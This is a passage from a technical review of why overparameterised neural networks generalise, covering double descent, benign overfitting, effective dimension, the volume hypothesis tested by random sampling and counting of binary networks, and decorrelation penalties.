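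Textbooks explain the U by splitting error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging a model's predictions over many training sets. Variance is the error caused by changes in those predictions from one training set to the next. A small model has high bias because it can't follow the true pattern, and a larger one has high variance because it also follows the noise. On this account, error should keep rising once a model is large enough to fit the noise.

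### From 1989 to deep networks

The peak was known long before the term "double descent", and older papers called it "peaking". Maddox and colleagues trace it to papers by the physicist Manfred Opper and others from 1989 onwards. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, point to another 1989 paper, by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, as possibly the first to show it in linear regression.

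In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the double descent curve and found it in several kinds of model. One was a two-layer network whose first layer kept its random starting weights, so that only the output weights were fitted to the data. When the network was trained on 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the model had no predictive ability. With many more features, it did better than the best model with fewer than 10,000.

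The size of the output weights peaked in the same place. Beyond the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm. Adding features can't increase this minimum norm, because the model could give the new features a weight of zero. In a small example with ten data points, going from 40 random ReLU features to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

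They found a similar curve when they trained both layers of a network on 4,000 MNIST images. With ten outputs per image, the network had 40,000 numbers to match, and the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden neurons. By this rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to match every output exactly on ImageNet. Getting only the class right is easier, and Inception V3 fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer parameters.

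Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the curve in deeper networks. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet18s of different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, after replacing 15% of the labels with wrong ones. Test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could just fit the training set, and fell again up to the standard width. They repeated the experiment with other tasks and amounts of label noise:

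| Task and network | Wrong labels | Peak as the model grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Translation, transformers | None | Yes | No |

Without added noise, the ResNets' test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off near the threshold instead of peaking. For a five-layer convolutional network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, test error peaked with Adam but not with SGD.

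Nakkiran and colleagues think that label noise matters only because it makes the data harder for the network to model. Suppose the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect classifier would then exist, but the labels would affect the network just as noise does, so the same peak should appear.

### Longer training and more data

To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as

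EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error on n examples is at most ε }.

The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly, meaning with an average training error of at most ε. "Deep Double Descent" uses ε = 0.1, but gives no principled way to choose it. The paper hypothesises that making a model more complex lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise it when the two are close. Wrong labels and data augmentation both make the training set harder to fit, so they move the peak in test error towards larger models.

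Training for longer raises the EMC, so a single network can cross the threshold during training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose and fell again. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end, did best when training stopped early. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reviews possible reasons for the peak during training. One is that the network learns some useful features slowly. Another is that it learns features at different scales, and giving each layer its own step size can make the peak smaller.

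More data can also push a model back towards the threshold. In a German-to-English translation task, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made transformers of some sizes perform worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the same effect in a model simple enough that one can calculate the whole curve.

### Why the peak appears in linear regression

Suppose each input x is a list of p independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and its target is β·x plus noise with variance 1. A model learns weights b from n examples. Its expected squared error on a new input, leaving out the noise in the new target, is |b − β|².

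Above the threshold (p > n), gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. If the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs and ε is the list of noise values, this fit is

b = Πβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where Π = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects β onto the space spanned by the training inputs. The first term is the part of the truth that the model recovers, and the second is the noise it has absorbed.

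The average squared length of the second term is the average sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Entry i equals 1/dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from input i to the space spanned by the other n − 1 inputs. That space leaves p − n + 1 directions free, so dᵢ² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared Gaussian numbers, and the average of 1/dᵢ² is 1/(p − n − 1). Adding up the n entries gives

variance = n / (p − n − 1).

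Below the threshold, the same argument applied to the columns of X gives p/(n − p − 1). The formulas hold when p and n differ by at least two; otherwise, the expected error is infinite.

To fit the noise in one training example's label without changing its fit to the other examples, the model can use only the part of that example's input that the other inputs don't share. Near the threshold this part is tiny, so the weights have to be huge. With many more features, each input has a large part of its own, so small weights are enough.

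The model also loses some of the signal above the threshold. The training inputs span only n of the p dimensions, so on average the projection keeps a share n/p of |β|² and loses the rest:

squared bias = (1 − n/p)|β|².

With n = 100, the two parts are:

| Parameters p | Variance | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
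| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The formulas also show that more data can increase the error. With 200 parameters and |β|² = 1, the error rises from 1.5 with 100 examples to 21 with 190, then falls to 1.0 with 400.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), by Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani, analyses linear regression more generally, with n and p growing together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the linear model isolates one cause of the peak but leaves out feature learning, which deep networks can also use.

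### Why more parameters do not always win

Whether the second descent ends below the first depends on what the extra features contain. Take |β|² = 10 and consider two problems. In problem A, the true function uses exactly the p features in the model, so a larger model also faces a harder task. In problem B, the signal is spread evenly over 1,000 features and the model sees only the first p of them. The missing features then act as extra noise. The table gives the total error for the smallest exact fit (or ordinary least squares below the threshold), and for a fit with the best strength of weight decay for each size:

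| Parameters p | A: no penalty | A: best weight decay | B: no penalty | B: best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 110 | 9.9 |
| 110 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 119 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 18 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

(The weight-decay figures use a formula for large n and p, so they are approximate.)

In problem A, the lowest error above the threshold is about 5.4, at 148 parameters. Beyond that size, the loss of signal outweighs the fall in variance, and the error climbs towards 10, the error of always predicting zero. A model with 50 parameters does far better. In problem B, the largest model is the best of the five because each new feature adds signal that was missing, but it only just beats predicting zero.

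Well-chosen weight decay removes the peak from both problems. Error then rises steadily with size in A and falls steadily in B. The peak therefore comes from fitting noisy data without enough regularisation, and its height has little to do with whether extra parameters are useful.

### When fitting noise does little harm

With independent features of equal variance, a large model avoids the noise only by losing most of the signal as well. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. The answer depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix of the inputs. They define two effective ranks for the eigenvalues after the first k:

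r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

R₀ is the participation ratio of this matrix. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. This splits the directions into k* important ones, where the inputs vary a lot, and a long tail of unimportant ones. Up to constants, the noise then adds an error of

σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

where σ² is the noise variance. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows: k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n. The first means that there are few important directions compared with examples. The second means that the tail contains many more directions than there are examples, with variance spread fairly evenly among them. The third keeps the total variance of the inputs small enough for the model to recover the signal.

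Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten eigenvalues equal to 1, and a million equal to 0.00001. Then k* is 10, R₁₀ is a million and r₀ is 20, so the three ratios are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.02. The million small directions have a total variance of 10, and their effect on the ten large ones is almost identical to weight decay of strength 10. Since the data contribute about 1,000 along each large direction, the weights there shrink by only about 1%. The model uses the small directions to fit the noise, and on a new input their contributions are small and mostly cancel.

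Equal eigenvalues fail this test, because r₀ is then p, which is larger than n in any overparameterised model. A fixed infinite list of eigenvalues rarely passes. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k^α log^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. The conditions are much easier to satisfy when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. The eigenvalues can then fall off quickly, as long as every direction also has a small amount of extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

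The theorem covers a case that the volume bounds can't, in which a model fits a constant level of noise and still predicts well. But it assumes the features are given, whereas training shapes them in a deep network, so one would also have to explain why training produces the kind of eigenvalues the theorem requires.

### Effective dimension across the threshold

Maddox and colleagues tested whether their count of well-determined parameters, N_eff, could explain the curve. They trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100 and calculated N_eff from the Hessian of the training loss. N_eff rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell as the networks got wider, closely following the test loss. By this count, the widest networks were simpler than those that could only just fit the data.

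Among convolutional networks of different widths and depths with near-zero training loss, those with lower N_eff had lower test loss. Wide, shallow networks tended to have high N_eff and high test loss. With clean CIFAR-100 labels, the peak appeared in the test loss but not in the share of images misclassified. Maddox and colleagues had to corrupt 20% of the labels to produce a peak in the share misclassified. They computed N_eff from only 100 eigenvalues for each ResNet, so it could not exceed 100.

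A smaller experiment, on a network with 2,181 parameters, illustrates how data can leave some directions in weight space undetermined. Moving the weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions left every predicted class unchanged, whereas moving them 0.1 along the three steepest directions substantially shifted the boundary between classes.

Maddox and colleagues attribute the fall in N_eff to the growing volume of flat regions, the same conjecture that Wilson uses to explain why larger models compress better. The experiments don't test this conjecture directly.

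Curth and colleagues object that N_eff can't explain double descent in linear regression. Without weight decay, the constant α in its formula should go to zero. N_eff then becomes the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which stays at n for every model above the threshold. Fixing α at a positive value doesn't solve the problem, because adding a feature never lowers any eigenvalue of XXᵀ, so N_eff still can't fall. Maddox and colleagues did report a fall in N_eff in a linear model with 200 examples, which is hard to reconcile with this argument unless α or the scale of the matrix changed with the model's size.

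### Does the second descent depend on how one counts?

Curth and colleagues argue that the double descent Belkin and colleagues found outside deep learning comes from joining two curves end to end. One of the original experiments used decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once the tree fitted the training data it couldn't grow further, so they increased the count by averaging over more trees.

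Each part looks conventional when plotted separately. Error has a U or L shape as the number of leaves grows, and it falls as the number of trees grows. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They could even produce a second descent in models that never fitted their training data exactly. They found the same with boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

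In regression with random features, the switch is harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest exact fit with more than n features gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n principal components of those features. Beyond the threshold, extra features therefore improve the components, but the model still fits only n weights.

They then replaced the parameter count with a measure of how a model uses its training labels. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of those labels, f(x) = Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ, so they define

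p_test = n × the average over test inputs x of Σ sᵢ(x)².

A model that averages the k nearest training examples has a count of n/k. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count, the double descent curves for all three methods became U-shaped. The count has to be computed on test inputs because on the training inputs it always equals n for a linear model that interpolates, as do generalised degrees of freedom.

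This measure is very close to what it is meant to explain. If the noise has variance 1, Σ sᵢ(x)² is the variance of the prediction at x. In the linear example above, p_test is therefore 100 times the variance, and equals 102, 1,000, 1,111, 101 and 11 for the five model sizes. The count falls beyond the threshold because the variance falls, and that fall still needs an explanation. The measure also leaves out bias. The models with 50 and 200 parameters have almost the same count, but their errors in problem A are 1.0 and 6.0.

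Still, the argument shows that the second descent is compatible with classical statistics and that raw parameter counts are a poor measure of complexity. Wilson also thinks double descent has an ordinary explanation, and notes that it appears in linear models as well as in a ResNet-18. But Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues increased width in the same way on both sides of the threshold in their experiments, with no visible switch from one kind of parameter to another. There may be a hidden switch, as there is in regression, but the 2023 paper by Curth and colleagues doesn't settle whether there is.

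### When the peak disappears

In deep networks, too, the peak depends on the training procedure. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, says the peak appears when early stopping or regularisation is absent. There are exceptions, such as ResNets trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels, which still showed a peak when Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best point.

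*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that larger models did better in all its experiments, but that a peak at the threshold did not always appear. Label noise made the peak higher and moved it towards larger models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because early stopping prevents it.

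Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks can also remove the peak, as *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) notes in its review of work by Wilson and Izmailov. Each network's errors depend heavily on chance near the threshold, so averaging cancels many of them. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that averaging helped significantly in this region.

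The double descent peak may have different causes in different models. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) proves that double descent can occur in multilayer networks trained with a penalty on their weights. It attributes the peak to the penalty shrinking the learned function too much, whereas in unpenalised linear regression the cause is large weights that fit noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) states that the linear case is well understood but a complete theory for deep networks is still out of reach.

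### The second descent needs another explanation

Extra parameters make good fits possible, but something has to select them. Gradient descent from zero picks the smallest exact fit, which is why the second descent happens. With 1,000 parameters and 100 examples, the weights can move in 900 directions without changing any prediction on the training inputs. If a random vector of length 10 in those directions is added to the smallest exact fit in problem A, the model still fits every example, but its expected error rises from 9.1 to 109.

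Double descent is therefore better seen as a pattern that the other views have to explain than as a rival to them. Belkin and colleagues explain it by a preference for small norms, which is implicit regularisation, and Maddox and colleagues explain it by volume. Averaging over clones would also lower the variance as a network gets wider. But double descent also occurs in regression on fixed features, where no neurons could become alike during training, so correlated neurons can't be necessary for it.

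Being past the threshold also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, so their EMC was at least 50,000 in both cases, but only the networks trained on true labels did better than chance on new images.

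## Is gradient descent needed for good generalisation?

Suppose someone could pick networks at random from all those that fit a training set. No training process would have aligned their neurons or kept their weights small. If these networks usually predicted new cases as well as trained ones do, neither condensation nor implicit regularisation would be necessary for generalising well, though either might still help. If they did clearly worse, gradient descent would have to contribute something beyond fitting the data. The theorems on random interpolating networks rest on assumptions that are hard to check for real tasks, so researchers have also compared random and trained networks directly.

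### Guess-and-check

The simplest way to pick such a network is guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training set, and starts again if it makes a mistake. Any network that passes is an unbiased sample of the weight settings that fit the training set. Yoshida and colleagues used this method to test their theorem on small linear networks, because SGD might have been more likely to find some fits than others.

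Guess-and-check is feasible only for tiny datasets. If a random network labelled each image by a coin flip, it would match 32 two-class labels about once in every 4.3 billion (2³²) draws, which would take a little over an hour at a million draws a second. Matching 64 labels would take about 585,000 years at the same rate. Real labels need fewer draws because random networks favour simple functions, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of examples. The estimates by Valle Pérez and colleagues for two-class MNIST with 10,000 examples imply something like 10⁶⁰⁰ draws.

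### An early result for the volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and tested it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For guess-and-check, they drew each weight uniformly at random from between −1 and 1. The same network could classify every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, but the guessed networks were about as accurate as those trained with SGD, and much more accurate than linear models.

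This result depends on how one compares the networks. Once a ReLU network without biases fits the data, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any predicted class, as it does for a linear classifier. To remove this effect, Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights before computing the loss, then compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

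Comparing SGD-trained and randomly drawn networks only at equal loss does not fully test the volume hypothesis, which is about the typical network that fits the training data. If SGD reaches low-loss fits that random draws rarely find, that is part of gradient descent's contribution, and matching by loss removes it from the comparison.

With larger training sets and more classes, search methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements, also generalised about as well as SGD. But a step-by-step search is itself biased towards some solutions, so this result shows that gradients aren't essential without showing that networks picked at random from those that fit the training data generalise well.

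### SGD with better starting weights

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie to SGD's starting weights. Each method produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were drawn from between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard He initialisation, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same.

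Weights between −1 and 1 are very large for this network, so its outputs are large. Once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient almost vanish, and SGD practically stops with the decision boundary still close to some of them. With smaller starting weights, SGD continues and moves the boundary further away. Guess-and-check isn't affected, because the scale of the weights doesn't change the predicted classes.

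Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks whose randomly guessed weights already fitted the data. SGD improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the resulting networks did about as well as those trained from an ordinary start. SGD therefore did not get stuck at these random fits, although it did get stuck when Liu and colleagues started it from networks first trained on random labels.

Their second objection is to the claim that guessed networks improve with width. Chiang and colleagues had divided each network's output by the product of its layers' norms. A layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a layer with 100 singular values equal to 1 has a norm of 10, even though it never lengthens its input. Dividing by these norms therefore tends to shrink the outputs of wide networks too much, and the same rescaled loss means different things at different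 widths. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found in the network's output on the data. Among guessed networks with similar losses on this scale, accuracy fell as width increased.

Because the answer depended on the scale, they based their main conclusions on average test accuracy. Wider networks did better with SGD but hardly any better with guess-and-check, and the chance that a random network fitted the data stayed about the same. Deeper networks did worse with guess-and-check, and either worse or no better with SGD. The results held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with at most 32 training images.

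### A case where width provably hurts

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that guess-and-check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The paper studied matrix factorisation, which Gunasekar and colleagues had used to study implicit regularisation. The number of factors corresponds to a network's depth, and their inner dimension to its width.

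Take again the 2 × 2 matrix whose first row is 1, 2 and whose second row is 2 followed by a blank. With two factors of width k, each entry is

W_ij = (1/√k) Σ_l a_il b_lj,

where the a's and b's are independent random numbers with mean zero. If k is 1, every such matrix has rank 1, so the three known entries force the blank to be 4. If k is very large, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, and the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Drawing matrices until the known entries fit then gives no information about the blank, whose average value stays at zero.

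Alexander and colleagues prove that, as the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The proof covers any fixed depth and activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. By contrast, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix at any width, if the network has two linear layers and the measurements are suitable.

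Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If each matrix stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the product of 20 would stretch it more than 3,000 times as much. A deep product is therefore close to rank 1. If the true matrix also has rank 1, a random product that fits the measurements is probably close to it, and the chance that it isn't falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth.

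This depth theorem requires linear layers, a true matrix of rank exactly 1 and a rescaling that keeps the product at unit size, so it covers a case in which the architecture's bias matches the answer. The width theorem fixes the required training error before letting the width grow, so it doesn't rule out that guess-and-check could generalise well at each width if the required error were made small enough for that width. It also excludes ReLU, but in experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width even with leaky ReLU.

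The width theorem is compatible with the guarantees by Buzaglo and colleagues and by Madhow and Wang, because those guarantees weaken as the network widens. For any fixed number of examples, they stop being informative once the network is wide enough.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating how many states of a system have a given energy, even when those states are too rare to find by random sampling. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small network that separates points on spirals. Most parameter settings with no training errors had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

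Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; final version 2026) extended the approach to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They treated the weights as particles in a molecular simulation and estimated the entropy (the logarithm of the volume of weight space) for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the networks in the largest volume generally performed better on test data than those trained with SGD. On MNIST they reached 76% accuracy, against 68% for SGD.

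The MNIST network had only 362 weights and learned from 250 images, so it was barely overparameterised. In a test with wider networks, the advantage over SGD shrank as width increased and disappeared at a width of 1,000. The trend would have to be the opposite for the volume hypothesis to explain why very large networks generalise.

### Counting networks with binary weights

The guess-and-check experiments favoured SGD, while the simulations favoured random fits. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the amount of training data explains the difference. They tested this on ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They used three convolutional networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1: a base model with 75,958 weights, a deeper one with 76,282 and a wider one with 151,862.

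With binary weights, volume is just a count. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The base model has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings, so nobody can list them. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk:

1. Flip a few weights (usually three to nine) and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), using the current estimates of g, or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, undo it.
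3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and start counting visits again. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

If one pair of accuracies has a million settings and another has a thousand, an ordinary random walk spends 1,000 times as long at the first. Dividing by the correct values of g cancels this difference, so equal numbers of visits indicate that the estimates are right. The algorithm can therefore measure very rare settings without waiting to reach them by chance.

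To speed this up, Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies into overlapping parts, each with its own walk, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. They covered only training sets with at most five errors and a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours (almost 27 days).

Among settings with no training errors, the count fell steeply on both sides of its peak. A random fit would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak, so Pakman and colleagues compared the peak with gradient training. They trained the binary networks with an adapted form of gradient descent, using either the whole training set at each step (full batch) or small random batches (SGD). The table gives the lead of gradient training over random fits, in percentage points of test accuracy:

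| Dataset and network | Full batch, 30 images | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
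| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Every lead shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight of the twelve shrank and four grew. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, was for the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch training. That network's accuracy varied by about five points from run to run, so the increase may be due to chance. The other three increases, all with SGD, were about one point or less.

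Full-batch training did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the lead over random fits doesn't come from the randomness of small batches. The full-batch results on CIFAR-10 agree with this.

### How much the shrinking lead settles

Random fits generalise. With 600 MNIST images, the base model's random fits reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for full-batch gradient descent and 10% for guessing. They achieved 83% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing, up from 38% with 30 images. So the architecture and the data account for much of the generalisation in these networks, and the training path isn't necessary for that part.

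But a lead measured in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 MNIST images, the base model's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. This ratio of errors also rose overall for the deeper and wider networks. On Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three networks, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base model. So whether more data makes gradient descent matter less depends on the dataset and on the measure.

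Gradient descent also needed much less data. In all six combinations of dataset and network, networks trained on 300 images with either full batches or SGD were more accurate than random fits to 600. Three training set sizes are too few to tell whether this lead disappears with more data, and the largest was only 1% of the full MNIST training set.

Dataset size doesn't fully reconcile the earlier studies either. Pakman and colleagues describe the simulations by Yang and colleagues as using large samples, but the MNIST set in those simulations had 250 images. Random fits beat SGD by 8 points there, whereas SGD led by 6.5 to 14.9 points in the binary networks with 300 MNIST images. Network size is an obvious candidate explanation, since one study used 362 weights and the other at least 75,958. The studies also differed in the type of weights, the sampling method and the quality of the SGD training.

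The effects of width and depth on random fits are just as inconsistent:

| Study | Model | Wider | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | LeNet | Better, at matched loss | Not compared here |
| Peleg and Hein | LeNet, fully connected, small ResNet | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary convolutional networks | Better in five of six cases | Mixed |

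Binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones. None of them can be zero, so a network can't switch off its surplus neurons in the way the volume theorems assume. Pakman and colleagues chose binary weights to make counting possible, and don't present them as a model of large-scale training.

They also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a fit generalises depends on the true labels of new cases as well as on the training set. In their view, the architecture's preference for simple functions explains why networks generalise, and good fits fill a large volume only when the true function is simple enough.

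### An experiment that could decide

For networks of realistic size, one shortcut is to measure the volume around a trained network, meaning how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) did this and found smaller volumes around networks that had overfitted. But the volume around one solution doesn't determine what a random draw would find, because many small regions can add up to a large volume, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes.

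Another approach, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every step of SGD. If run for long enough with small steps, it samples weight settings at random, strongly favouring those with low training loss. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) compared it with ordinary SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using three networks for each dataset. On MNIST, the test errors were 5.0%, 5.5% and 3.2% with the added noise, against 3.6%, 3.6% and 3.1% for SGD. On CIFAR-10, they were 17.2%, 17.8% and 9.0%, against 14.2%, 14.2% and 9.3%.

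For the third network on each dataset, the two methods gave almost equal results, which is encouraging for the volume hypothesis. However, the noisy method also follows gradients. If it hasn't run long enough for its starting point to stop mattering, its results still reflect the path of gradient descent, not just the volume of good fits.

A decisive experiment would use a standard network with continuous weights and thousands of training examples. It would sample from the weight settings that fit the data, with weights drawn from the same distribution as SGD's starting weights. On tiny training sets, the sampler should reproduce the results of guess-and-check. On large ones, it should reach the same test accuracy from very different starting points, including a well-trained network and a fit that generalises badly, like those Liu and colleagues produced. If the accuracies differ, the sampler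 has not run long enough for its results to be independent of the starting point.

The sampled networks would then be compared with networks trained by well-tuned gradient descent to the same training accuracy, without weight decay or altered copies of the images. Repeating this at several widths, depths and training set sizes would show any trend. If the ratio of the sampled networks' test error to the trained networks' test error approached 1 as the training set grew, volume would be enough to explain generalisation in that network. If the ratio stayed well above 1, gradient descent would be contributing to generalisation, and comparing how alike the neurons are in the sampled and trained networks would help to identify how.

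## Do correlated neurons cause good generalisation or only accompany it?

Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, proposed that very large networks generalise because their neurons' activity becomes correlated during training, which keeps the learned function simple. Their evidence is indirect. Near any given input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function, because each neuron is either on or off. Szymanski and colleagues computed this linear function at each of N training images. For every pair of functions, they then recorded the share of images that both would put in the same class. If the λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of this N × N table, divided by their sum, the network's conceptual capacity is

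K = −Σ λ̂ᵢ log₂ λ̂ᵢ.

A network that uses one linear function everywhere has K = 0, and eight equally common functions that never agree give K = 3.

For both VGG16 and ResNet101, K was lower with true labels than with random ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the experimenters mixed more randomly labelled images into a CIFAR-10 training set, K and the test error rose together. However, ResNet101 had a lower K than VGG16 and a higher test error. The experiments altered K and the test error by changing the labels. They didn't directly manipulate the correlation between neurons, so they can't show that correlated neurons made the networks generalise.

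### Penalising correlated activations

A more direct test is to train networks with a penalty on correlation. If correlated neurons are what makes a network generalise, the penalty should raise test error. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, found the opposite. Their penalty, called DeCov, is

½ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²,

where C_ij is the covariance between the activations of neurons i and j over a batch of images. They applied it near the output of convolutional networks, with and without dropout:

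| Dataset | Accuracy on | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training images | 100.0% | 99.1% | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | 75.2% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training images | 99.8% | 87.4% | 77.9% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Test images | 38.5% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet | Training images | 71.7% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| ImageNet | Held-out images | 58.7% | 59.0% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

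DeCov is an intervention, and it helped on all three datasets, though barely on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network trained with DeCov misclassified 11% of its training images, so the penalty worked partly by preventing a close fit, as early stopping does. The result is therefore little evidence about why networks that fit every training label generalise. Ordinary weight decay, tuned for the same network, reached only 75.3% test accuracy, so DeCov did more than shrink the weights.

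DeCov also penalises covariance rather than correlation, so a network can lower the penalty without making its neurons less correlated. For example, dividing a layer's activations by 10 and multiplying its output weights by 10 leaves the network's function and every correlation unchanged, but makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller.

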